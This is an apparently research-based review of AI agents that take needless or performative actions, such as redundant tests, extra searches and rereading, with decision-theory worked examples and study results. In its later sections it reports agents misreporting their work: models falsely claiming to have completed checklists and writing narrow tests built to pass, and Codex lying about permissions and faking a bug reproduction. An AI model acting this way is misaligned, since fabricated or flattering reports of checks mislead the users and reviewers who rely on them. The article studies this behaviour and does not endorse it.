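# AI agents that take actions to look diligent instead of making progress

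## What does it mean for an agent to act for show?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. Agents write software, search the web and handle office tasks this way, and a single job can take dozens or hundreds of actions. Most of these actions gather information or change something, but an agent may also rerun a test whose result it already has, or open a file that has no bearing on the job. The record then looks more thorough than the work was. An agent acts for show when it takes a useless step because the step looks careful, or because training encouraged the step for that reason. Researchers study the waste mostly under the name "tool overuse", while a largely separate literature deals with AI systems that make their work look better than it is. Acting for show falls under both subjects.

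Readers can often tell from a record of an agent's run whether an action helped, but they can rarely tell why the agent took it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action outside the model, such as running a command. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final message.

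As an example, suppose that a user reports that a booking site rejects 29 February 2028. A short run might go like this:

1. *Search.* The agent searches the code for the function that checks dates. The result names one file.
2. *Read.* It opens the file and finds a rule that gives February 28 days in every year.
3. *Edit.* It changes the rule so that leap years get a 29th.
4. *Test.* It runs the tests for date handling, and they pass.
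5. *Submit.* It hands over the changed code, the patch, with a short message.

Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives much the same sequence for a request to fix failing tests, and adds that each tool use gives the model new information for its next step. Nothing in the loop enforces this design, so the harness executes a fifth identical test run exactly as it executed the first.

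Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define a trajectory, the full record of a run, as a sequence of triples of thought, action and result. They collected 120 trajectories from three programming agents and labelled how each step related to the next. They use "repetition" for the same action taken again without new effect, and their example is an agent rerunning a test without changing the code. They use "no influence" for a result that has little or no effect on what the agent does next. Both labels describe what happened after a choice, so they don't establish whether the choice was bad or why the agent made it.

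In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) describe the steps in such a run with two terms from 1994 cognitive science work by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. A pragmatic action moves the task forward, and an epistemic action improves the basis for a later choice. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube is pragmatic. Rotating the whole cube to see its back is epistemic, because it leaves the puzzle unchanged but makes the next move easier to judge. In the booking example, the edit and the submission are pragmatic, and the search, the read and the test are epistemic. A needless action is neither pragmatic nor epistemic. Liu and colleagues warn that "purpose is not visible in an action's surface form", and they want the record to include the decision the agent was facing and the change in evidence it expected, neither of which appears in a list of tool calls.

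### What training rewards

Agents get many of their working habits from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this as a kind of selection, in which a pattern inside the model gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. The pattern can be as simple as a reflex, such as the essay's example of a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near.

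An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the submitted patch passes a set of tests. A process reward scores individual steps or the way the agent did the work. When no program can check the answer, developers can use an AI grader, a language model that scores another model's answer or its whole trajectory. They can also combine scores. *The behavioral selection model* describes a hypothetical coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus an AI grader's score.

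How the agent is graded matters here because an outcome reward is the same whether the agent ran its tests once or nine times. If an AI grader reads the trajectory, the eight extra runs can raise the score if the grader treats them as care, or lower it if the grader treats them as waste.

### When is a check worth making?

Decision theory has an exact answer. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a result first, less the cost of learning it. Liu and colleagues restate the selection rule, which they credit to Ronald Howard's work of 1966. The agent compares every available epistemic action *e*, along with the option of committing at once, and picks the one with the highest

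E[V(I_e)] − c(e)

where I_e is the evidence after the action, V is the expected value of the decision the agent can then make, and c(e) is the cost. Committing at once costs nothing and leaves the evidence as it is. (Definitions multiply once the decision maker dislikes risk, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains. The example below uses plain averages.)

Suppose the agent has finished its edit to the booking site, and the patch has a 0.1 probability of being wrong. Submitting a wrong patch would take up 100 minutes of somebody's time, while repairing it before submission would take 10 minutes. A perfectly reliable test takes 1 minute.

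- Submitting without a test has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10.
- Testing first, and repairing the patch if the test fails, has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

The information is therefore worth 9, or 8 after subtracting 1 for running the test. All of that gain comes from the one case in ten where the test fails and the agent repairs its work instead of submitting it. In the other nine, the test passes and the agent submits what it would have submitted anyway. The test was still worth running in those nine cases because the agent couldn't know beforehand that it would pass.

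Now suppose the agent runs the same test again on the same code. If the test is deterministic, meaning that the same code always produces the same result, the agent already knows what the result will be. The second run can't change what the agent should do, but it raises the expected loss from 2 to 3.

Many real tests are flaky, meaning they can give different results on unchanged code because of timing, a network connection or random data. Suppose that a wrong patch passes each run with probability 0.3, independently of other runs, and that a correct patch always passes. One pass then lowers the chance that the patch is wrong from 10 per cent to about 3.2 per cent. A second run would save about 2 on average and costs 1, so it is worthwhile. After two passes the chance is about 1 per cent, and a third run would save only about 0.6, so the agent should stop. The table gives the average costs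 when the agent runs the test up to a set number of times and repairs the patch at the first failure.

| Maximum runs | Testing | Repairs | Wrong patches submitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 4.70 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 3.74 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 4.08 |

When a test sometimes fails correct patches, it can be worth rerunning after a failure. If a wrong patch always fails and a correct one fails a fifth of the time, then after one failure the patch is still more likely right than wrong, by about 64 to 36. Repairing it immediately costs 10, while rerunning the test once and repairing only after a second failure costs about 5.9 on average.

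These calculations depend heavily on the runs being independent. If the test file contains no case for 29 February, a wrong patch that passes once will pass every time, however flaky the rest of the file may be, so the agent needs a different test. Drawing on years at a chip company, Luu argues in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than one test run a thousand times in the same machine time. Even a first run is worthless if the test could not have failed. With the figures above, a test that catches a wrong patch with probability *q* saves 9*q* on average, so it is worth running only if *q* is above one in nine.

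A fact can be new to the agent without changing what it should do. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which an operator holds facts that the agent lacks, and used optimization software to work out which of those facts change the best plan. In one task, the agent schedules door-to-door rides with two vehicles. Learning that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 changes the best schedule, but learning that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 does not, although it sounds just as important. In another task, the agent blends candy for profit. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3250 to $2800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so asking about the price could not have avoided the $450 drop.

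Their measure for this is regret. When an agent doesn't know whether a fact holds, it can choose the plan that limits the damage, and regret is the most that plan can still lose. If the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds, regret is zero. The value of information is also zero in that situation, but it averages over the two cases instead of taking the worse one. Regret also depends on what else the agent knows, so a question that is worth asking at the start of a run can be hardly worth asking near the end. For example, the 10:00 deadline has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, and 0.007 for one that has already learned every other hidden fact.

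An action can also look redundant but be useful. Codex and Claude Code both replace a long conversation with a summary when it nears the limit of what the model can take in, and the summary can drop details. An agent that then reopens the date file appears to repeat itself, but the second reading is informative because the file's text is no longer in front of it. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, what matters is whether an action improves the decision this agent can make, and a new presentation of old evidence may do that.

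### Needless actions and actions for show

An action is informative if, when the agent chose it, its result could have changed what the agent should do next. A needless action could neither inform the agent nor advance the task. The definition says "should" so that the agent's later mistakes don't affect whether an action counts as informative. If a test fails and the agent submits the patch anyway, the test was still informative, but the agent didn't use the result. The third run of the flaky test is an intermediate case. It could have changed the agent's next step, but it used more resources than that chance justified. The agent misjudged whether the run was worthwhile, but the run wasn't pointless, so it shouldn't be called needless.

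Tool overuse, the usual term in the literature, means something slightly different from acting for show. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tool calls that bring no new information and to calls made when the model's own knowledge is enough to answer correctly. Its experiments counted a question as simple if the model got it right without tools in at least half of eight attempts. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time could still gain a good deal from a calculator, so a call on a "simple" question is not necessarily needless.

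Hindsight causes a related difficulty. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate need (can the model do the task acceptably alone?), utility (how much better or worse does it do with the tool?) and affordability (does the gain justify the cost?). They measure utility by running each task with and without the tool and subtracting the scores. This cleanly measures what a call achieved, but it would give a score of zero to the test above that passed in nine cases out of ten. Wu and colleagues state that a policy with access to both outcomes is an upper bound that no agent could follow in advance. A single trajectory contains only one of the two outcomes, so *ToolGate* (2026), which trains a filter to block unhelpful tool calls, relies on an approximation.

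An action is for show only if its appearance influenced the agent's choice or the training that shaped that choice. Most causes of needless actions have nothing to do with appearance. The agent may misjudge what it already knows or have lost track of an earlier result. It may also have learned the action from training that rewarded only outcomes. If successful attempts happened to include running the tests three times, and the reward did not penalize this, training can reinforce all three runs along with the edit that solved the task. Zeng and colleagues argue that outcome-only rewards encourage overuse in roughly this way.

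Training could produce such an action without any intention on the agent's part. Over thousands of attempts, some trajectories happen to end with an extra run of the full test suite, and an AI grader scores them a little higher because they look careful. Each update makes the extra run slightly more likely in similar situations, until the agent does it routinely. The habit is performative because training reinforced it for looking careful, even if nothing in the agent represents the grader.

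An agent is deliberately trying to impress when it chooses an extra test run because it expects the run to look good to the user or grader. *The behavioral selection model* makes a more general distinction. A reward-seeking agent picks the actions it believes will score well, while a patchwork of narrower drives and rote habits can earn the same reward without any such belief. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* makes a similar distinction. A model can exploit a loophole by following a learned rule of thumb, without reasoning about the grader, while another model can avoid every loophole and still cater to what it thinks the grader values.

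The most detailed first-hand account is Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws mainly on its author's work with two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the AI tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. The author suspects that most of it comes from "subconscious" drives and heuristics, with little active planning. Some of the essay's observations don't fit a clean division between habit and planning, though. When asked whether it had completed all the instructions, the model would typically admit at once that it had not, so the information was available to it in some form while it wrote a glowing report. These are one heavy user's impressions from unusually hard tasks, so they are good evidence that the behaviour occurs but much weaker evidence about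 what causes it.

Whether an agent acts out of habit or is deliberately performing matters in practice, even where the behaviour looks the same. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. A habit should appear wherever the situation resembles training, whether or not anybody will read the log, while a deliberate performance should change with the agent's beliefs about its audience. If developers start to penalise extra test runs, the habit should fade, but an agent that is trying to impress might look for another way to do so.

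Writers also use "performative" for a model's reasoning text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the word when measurements of a model's internal activity show that it is already strongly confident of an answer, but it keeps producing reasoning that does not reveal this. The finding is about text, and it does not depend on the model writing for an audience. Unnecessary reasoning and unnecessary test runs may have a common cause, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

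### Hard cases

Repeating a check can be worthwhile before an irreversible step. Suppose the date fix also means correcting old bookings in a live database. Claude Code can undo its file edits, because it saves a copy of each file first, but according to Anthropic it cannot do the same for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. A mistake would therefore do far more harm. If the loss in the flaky-test example were 10,000 instead of 100, a sixth run would still be worthwhile but a seventh would not, even though six identical runs look like a malfunction in a log. However high the stakes, a check is useless if its result is already certain, because it cannot reveal anything new. Recounting the affected bookings just before the change is informative if other people are using the database, but needless if nothing could have altered the count since the agent last looked.

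Agents can also fail by checking too little. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on consequential tasks and found that failures often came from incomplete investigation or premature action. A definition of acting for show that counted every repeated check as waste would push agents further toward these failures.

**Evidence for a human reviewer.** The agent has tested its patch and now records a video of the booking page accepting 29 February. The agent learns nothing from the video, but the recording still advances the task because the person deciding whether to accept the patch may learn a lot from it. Luu considers some such artefact necessary for anything that a human will review, and found that having the agent produce one somewhat reduced the number of false bug reports. An action meant for an audience is therefore not always for show. Whether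 this recording is for show depends on whether it could have shown the patch failing and given the reviewer a reason to reject it.

Tests that an agent writes itself often do poorly by that standard. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, says agents aim to make them "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". The Redwood Research author likewise found that the models tended to avoid testing a whole program from end to end and favoured narrow tests that were very likely to pass. The author guesses that failing tests went with low rewards in training, so the models learned to avoid them while seeming to test well. But the author also suggests bad judgement about testing as a partial cause, and the tests would look alike under either explanation.

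**Exploration that finds nothing.** Before submitting, the agent searches for other places in the code that have their own February rule and finds none. The search was informative because a hit would have meant another edit, though Bouzenia and Pradel's "no influence" label might well fit it, since it changed nothing. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) applies the same idea in its instructions for labelling search actions as critical, exploratory or noisy. The labeller judges, from only the history up to that point, whether the action has a meaningful chance of changing the state of the search. An action that would have been useful earlier counts as noisy once its question has been answered. By that rule, the first search for other February rules is exploratory, but repeating it two steps later with the code unchanged is noisy.

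Sometimes the agent fabricates a check, reporting a search, a reading or a test that never took place. This false statement about the trajectory does more harm than a redundant test, which at least produces a true result. The Redwood Research author saw a simple case after allowing the model to stop only once it had stated that it had gone through an entire checklist. The model sometimes made this statement falsely. Such reports are a kind of overselling, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of the coding sessions it examined.

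Comparing an agent's claims with its tool calls will expose the simple form, but Luu describes a case that is harder to detect. Codex claimed that a particular change to a program had introduced a bug, and said that it had confirmed this with a test. Asked for a video from the normal test environment, it falsely said that it lacked the permissions and supplied a recording from a different setup, in which the feature worked before the change and broke after it. Luu tried the steps by hand and found that Codex had faked the bug in an artificial browser environment. Checking only whether a test had run would not have exposed the fabrication, because Codex had run one, but it had never reproduced the bug in the real program as it claimed.

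## How common are searches, file reads and test runs that do not help?

Agents take many actions that turn out not to help. Models run code for sums they can do without it, and research agents keep searching long after they stop finding new evidence. It is harder to tell how many of these actions were needless, because researchers mostly record what an action achieved, such as whether it changed the answer or found a new document. A sensible check, such as the test of the booking patch, can look useless on all such measures.

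### Tool calls on easy questions

Zeng and colleagues looked for unnecessary tool use on questions that a model can answer alone. They used the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. For each of 16 models, they classed a problem as simple if the model got it right in at least half of eight unaided attempts, and as complex otherwise. Each model then tried all the problems again with the option of running code in a Python interpreter.

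On simple problems the models made 0.93 interpreter calls per problem on average, but the rate varied widely. GLM-4.6 made 0.09 calls and GPT-5.2 made 0.10, while ReTool-32B, whose developers trained it with reinforcement learning to solve problems with code, made 3.09. The models called the interpreter only slightly more often on complex problems, whereas a model that called it only when it needed help would do so much more often. The six leading models averaged 0.53 calls on simple problems and 0.58 on complex ones, and six general-purpose open models averaged 0.86 and 0.93.

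To measure knowledge more finely, Zeng and colleagues ran 1,024 unaided attempts at each problem and grouped the problems by the share of attempts that were right. They also added harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Tool calls did not fall consistently as the share of right answers rose, as they would have if models called tools according to need. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per problem on those it solved alone more than 90 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they solved alone less than 20 per cent of the time. Yet Qwen3-8B gained most from the tool on problems it solved alone between 20 and 40 per cent of the time, and above about 80 per cent its accuracy was lower with the tool than without.

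This is better evidence of waste than the division into simple and complex problems, since a call can rarely improve the answers of a model that is already right 95 per cent of the time. The exact numbers are less reliable. Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.56 calls on simple problems in the first experiment, so its call rate evidently depended a good deal on the set-up.

Models were also less accurate on simple problems when they had access to the interpreter. Average accuracy fell from 93.2 to 86.4 per cent for the leading models and from 95.8 to 81.3 per cent for the general open ones. Llama 3.2 3B did worst, falling from 88.6 to 39.4 per cent. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra text that each call adds to what the model has to read, but the calls cannot explain all of it. On the 15 AIME problems that were simple for GLM-4.6, its accuracy fell by 15.8 points although it made only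 0.07 calls per problem. At most 7 per cent of its attempts can have included a call, so most of that drop must have had another cause, perhaps the tool instructions in the prompt or chance, given so few problems.

The sorting probably also exaggerates the loss. Some problems count as simple only because the model got lucky in its eight attempts, and it will tend to do worse on those when it tries again, with or without tools. A few entries also look like measurement errors. Only 360 of the 1,319 grade-school problems were classed as simple for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 1,092 for the small Llama 3.2 3B, and Zeng and colleagues mention that they removed some samples after problems accessing the models. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how often models make unnecessary calls than of how much harm those calls do.

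The clearest examples of needless calls came from a test in which none of the available tools were relevant to the request. The leading models still called a tool in 19.8 per cent of cases, and the open models did so in 37.5 per cent.

### Searches that bring up nothing new

Wasted searches are harder to identify than wasted calls to a Python interpreter, because the interpreter gives a definite result, while a search may come back empty for reasons the agent could not have foreseen. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, estimated how many searches a model could have left out. For each question that a model handled correctly, they cut its record back one search at a time and made it answer from what remained. They took the smallest number of searches that still gave a correct response as the optimum. Six models, mostly from 2024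 and 2025, averaged 0.620 searches per question where 0.364 would have been enough, or about 70 per cent more than necessary.

The excess is small in absolute terms, roughly one extra search for every four questions. It is visible only in hindsight, and the calculation leaves out questions the model got wrong, where it may have wasted far more searches.

Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make. It handled about 57 per cent of questions correctly with no searches, 60 per cent with at most one and 61 per cent with at most three. Raising the limit as far as 19 brought no further gain.

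The flat average combines two opposite changes. Half of the 1,188 questions have no proper answer, because they ask about something unknown, rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The right response to these is to decline, point out the problem or ask what the user means. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent but lowered the rate of correct refusals on the others from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. The drop in correct refusals is somewhat uncertain, because the AI grader that judged them agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 sampled cases.

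Repeated searches are closest to needless on these unanswerable questions. A search may reveal a false premise, but it can't reveal which Georgia the user meant. Xie and colleagues suggest that models treat an unanswerable question as one they haven't searched enough to answer. Documents mostly record what people know, and only 13 to 22 per cent of those retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer.

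In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) compared six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions whose clues are scattered across a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents relevant to each question. Liu and Zhu divided each run into episodes, each consisting of one search and any documents the agent opened before its next search. Depending on the agent, only 6 to 23 per cent of episodes found a relevant document that the agent had not already found. Another 20 to 29 per cent returned relevant documents it had seen before, and 50 to 70 per cent returned nothing relevant.

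Between 77.5 and 93.6 per cent of episodes added no new evidence, partly because a question has only about six relevant documents on average. An agent that makes 30 searches can therefore hardly have more than six productive episodes, or 20 per cent, however well it searches. Searches that only rule out a wrong answer will also usually count as unproductive. For example, one question asked for a bird and gave clues about a state, including its population growth and the height of its capitol building. Kimi K2.6 checked candidates such as Texas, Washington and Arizona against the clues and arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird after 37 searches. GLM 5.1 made 38 searches on the same question, but it settled on an Indian state, forced the remaining clues to fit and named a Himalayan bird.

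Still, comparing the agents suggests that much of the searching was avoidable. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1 per cent of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0 per cent correctly with a median of 33. Where the agents disagreed on a question, those that answered correctly had made 14 fewer searches on average. After an agent had found a document with enough information to work out the answer, 58 to 74 per cent of its later episodes added nothing new. In a smaller comparison on the live web, GLM 5.1 was again the most accurate of four agents and made the fewest calls.

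Long searches are at least partly a result of failure. Unsuccessful runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, and in 48 to 64 per cent of the unsuccessful runs the agent never found a document that contained the answer. An agent that hasn't found the answer has good reason to keep looking, and Liu and Zhu call this "rational continuation under failed retrieval". Its queries were at fault, but seldom because it repeated them word for word. Excluding malformed calls, near-identical consecutive queries made up 5.0 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's moves and at most 1.5 per cent of the other agents'. Late searches sometimes helped, since in roughly one correct run in ten the agent first found a sufficient document after its twentieth search.

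Agents can reword a query and still get much the same results. *ITER* (2026) analyses 26,482 trajectories from Tongyi DeepResearch, in which each search returned ten documents. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new to the agent at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward. The analysis does not measure whether the new documents were relevant, so the later searches may still have been useful.

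How much an agent searches also depends on its settings and on what it finds. In *DeepStress* (2026), agents built on GPT models searched much more at high reasoning effort than at low, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. They also generally searched more when the experimenters made the documents worse. Extra searching is a reasonable reaction to poor documents, so a high search count alone is weak evidence of waste.

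On some tasks, systems that search more tend to get better results. *LifeSearch* (2026) scores research reports on everyday and work questions for correctness, coverage and evidence. Across 12 systems, the average number of interactions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the score. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86.2 iterations and scored 63.4 per cent, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11.0 and scored 37.1 per cent. The systems also differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that the extra searches raised the scores. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the contrast with Liu and Zhu's results. A BrowseComp question has one short answer, so an agent has no reason to continue once it has found and confirmed that answer, whereas a report can keep improving as the agent gathers more sources.

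### Tests that agents write themselves

Coding agents often write new tests while working on a problem, which looks like good practice. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 runs to see how writing tests relates to solving the task. The runs used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, where a task counts as solved when the agent's patch passes the benchmark's own tests. The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Its standard prompt includes the line "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust", but leaves it to the model whether and how to test.

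In 3,000 of the runs, six models each attempted all 500 tasks with the standard prompt.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and solved nearly as many tasks as the best model, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them almost every time and solved fewer. But the models differ in ability, and Kimi might have solved even fewer tasks without its tests. A given model wrote test files about as often in successful runs as in unsuccessful ones. Kimi, for example, wrote them in 97.5 per cent of its successful runs and 97.8 per cent of its unsuccessful ones.

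Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files with names that mark them as tests. The table leaves out cases where an agent runs a project's existing tests or tries out a function with a one-off command, so a low count for GPT-5.2 does not mean that it hardly tests its work.

For the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any new test files or scripts. They then compared each run with the same model's earlier run on the same task.

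| Model | Instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points |

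The totals differ by 0 to 13 tasks out of 500, and none of the differences is statistically significant. If new test files were essential to these agents, the totals would have differed much more. But this doesn't prove the tests were useless, because the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

For example, with the new prompt Kimi solved 43 tasks that it had failed before and failed 56 that it had solved. If the prompt made no difference, each of those 99 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 23 per cent of the time, far too often to rule out chance. To pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, the split would have had to reach about 60 to 39, a net loss of 21 tasks. A real loss of 10 or 15 tasks could therefore go undetected. The interval for Kimi runs from 32 fewer solved tasks to 6 more.

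The instruction also allowed Kimi and DeepSeek to run existing tests, so the comparison covers only new test files. For every model except GPT-5.2, the earlier runs used an older release of the harness, which might have affected the results slightly.

GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under each prompt, but under the second it solved 27 tasks that it had failed under the first and failed 27 that it had solved. Writing tests may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, since a test with a wrong expectation can steer the agent away from a correct repair. The changes may instead be ordinary variation between attempts. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so there is not enough data to tell which explanation is right.

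Looking only at the tasks where an agent complied gives a biased measure of whether its tests helped. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it gained 28 solutions and lost 49. These tasks included a disproportionate share of its earlier successes, because it had originally written test files in 92.3 per cent of its successful runs and only 82.5 per cent of its unsuccessful ones. Some of those successes would have become failures on a rerun even if DeepSeek had kept writing tests, so the net loss doesn't show that the tests had been useful.

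The contents of the files suggest what the agents used them for. Chen and colleagues counted assertions, which raise an error if a condition is false, and print statements, which display a value and let the program continue. In the booking example, an assertion that the site accepts 29 February 2028 would fail if the patch were wrong. A print statement would display "False" and the program would finish normally, so the agent would have to notice the output and understand that the patch was wrong.

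The files from five models contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, or about five to one. (GPT-5.2 wrote too few files to include.) In its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions per task. Most of the prints displayed results, intermediate values or the contents of objects. Much of what these agents call testing therefore seems to be a way of looking at what the program does, which can be informative even when the file has no condition that could fail.

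The same fact is also consistent with the agent writing test files to impress a reviewer, who may see several files run without errors and assume that they checked more than they did. But counts of statements cannot establish that motive, and the standard prompt had recommended testing anyway. The counts also do not show how often a printed value changed the agent's next edit, which would determine whether the files were worth writing.

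### Rereading, repeated searches and verification

When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 4.8 times on tasks they solved and 6.5 times on tasks they failed. Most comparisons of this kind also show more activity in failed runs, but a hard task can cause both the extra activity and the failure.

Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, present TraceProbe, a program that applies fixed rules to trajectories and flags patterns that may indicate trouble. They ran it on 2,500 runs of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) and three models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5) in five combinations. Three of the patterns bear directly on wasted reading and searching:

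- A *search loop* is at least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit and no attempt to validate the code in between.
- *Re-read churn* means reading the same file at least three times within ten actions without editing it.
- A *redundant search* uses exactly the same query at least twice within ten actions.

The table gives the percentage of runs that contained each pattern. The difficulty levels come from estimates of how long a human programmer would need for the fix: under 15 minutes, 15 to 60 minutes, or more than an hour.

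| Runs | Search loop | Re-read churn | Redundant search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 41.1 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| Failed | 56.1 | 44.7 | 11.4 |
| On easy tasks | 34.2 | 25.5 | 7.7 |
| On medium tasks | 49.5 | 43.0 | 11.4 |
| On hard tasks | 67.6 | 51.6 | 12.9 |

All three patterns were more common in failed runs and on harder tasks. Agents failed 15 per cent of the runs on easy tasks and 60 per cent of those on hard ones, so the failed runs contain many more hard tasks. If search loops depended only on the three difficulty levels, we estimate from the published counts that they would appear in about 43 per cent of solved runs and 50 per cent of failed ones. Difficulty alone would thus produce about 6 points of the 15-point gap that Shu and colleagues observed for search loops, and about 5 points of the 11-point gap for re-read churn. The patterns do not explain all of the remaining gap either,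 because tasks within each level also vary in difficulty and the five combinations of harness and model differ in strength.

When Shu and colleagues applied the same rules to 266 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, search loops were still linked to failure. The link was weaker there for re-read churn, and redundant searches, which are exact repeats within ten actions, became slightly more common in solved runs than in failed ones. Redundant searches were the least reliable sign of failure of the three, although they look the most obviously wasteful.

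None of these patterns proves that an action was needless. Ten reads in a row may be a careful investigation of a large codebase, and three reads of one file may each cover a different part, since the rule is based only on the file's name. Shu and colleagues treat the patterns as signs that a run is worth inspecting, and find more useful evidence by aligning a failed run with a successful one on the same task. In the failed run, the agent often worked in different files or functions, so where it worked mattered as well as how much it did.

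Successful runs can also contain a lot of avoidable work. On one task from the pytest project, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reached a correct fix in 10 steps with no failed actions. OpenCode with GLM-5 also solved it, but took 49 steps and repeatedly failed and recovered.

Agents also differ in how widely they read. TraceProbe labels a read or search "off-anchor" if it succeeds but falls outside the files the reference solution changed. In OpenCode, these made up 10.2 per cent of the typical run's actions with Opus 4.6, 18.1 per cent with GLM-5 and 23.0 per cent with GPT-5.4. Reading such files is often sensible, because a programmer may need to understand code without changing it. But the large differences on identical tasks suggest some of the reading was optional.

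The figures on verification are a poor guide to whether final checks help. About 63 per cent of solved runs had no recognised validation command near the end, compared with 58 per cent of failed runs, but on SWE-bench Pro the failed runs were more likely to lack one. The program also recorded a passing validation command in no more than 4.4 per cent of runs for any combination, so either it misses much of the checking that agents do or their tests rarely ran cleanly in this set-up.

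In an earlier, smaller study of 120 trajectories from three older agents, Bouzenia and Pradel associated failure with repeating an identical action without following up on the result, but also with writing one fix after another without running tests in between. Only about 10 of each agent's 40 trajectories succeeded, so the comparison includes few successes.

Some repetition comes more from the harness than from the model. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Code and OpenCode solved similar numbers of tasks with the same model, Opus 4.6, but re-read churn appeared in 16.9 per cent of Claude Code runs and 43.6 per cent of OpenCode runs. One possible reason is that the harnesses return different amounts of a file per read, so an agent in one of them has to open the file several times to see all of it.

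## Do agents know when an action will tell them nothing?

Agents often have the information to skip a useless action. Most recognise a useless search result when asked. A simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity can also predict fairly well whether the model needs a tool, before the model writes anything. Yet agents keep querying a search tool after calling its last five results useless, and one agent sometimes inspected a key it had just correctly described as working. Many of these actions are therefore probably not caused by misjudgement. They could come from habit, caution or a wish to look careful, but experiments so far are much less able to distinguish between these causes.

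### A search tool that stops working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) gave agents a search tool and controlled when it failed. Each question required two facts from Wikipedia. The agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts, and it had eight actions, including its final answer. A failed search returned a paragraph from another question. The task had six versions. The tool always worked in one, always failed in another, recovered after one, two or three failures in three more, and failed from the third result onward in the last. An agent that always gave up early, or never gave up, therefore could not do well in every version.

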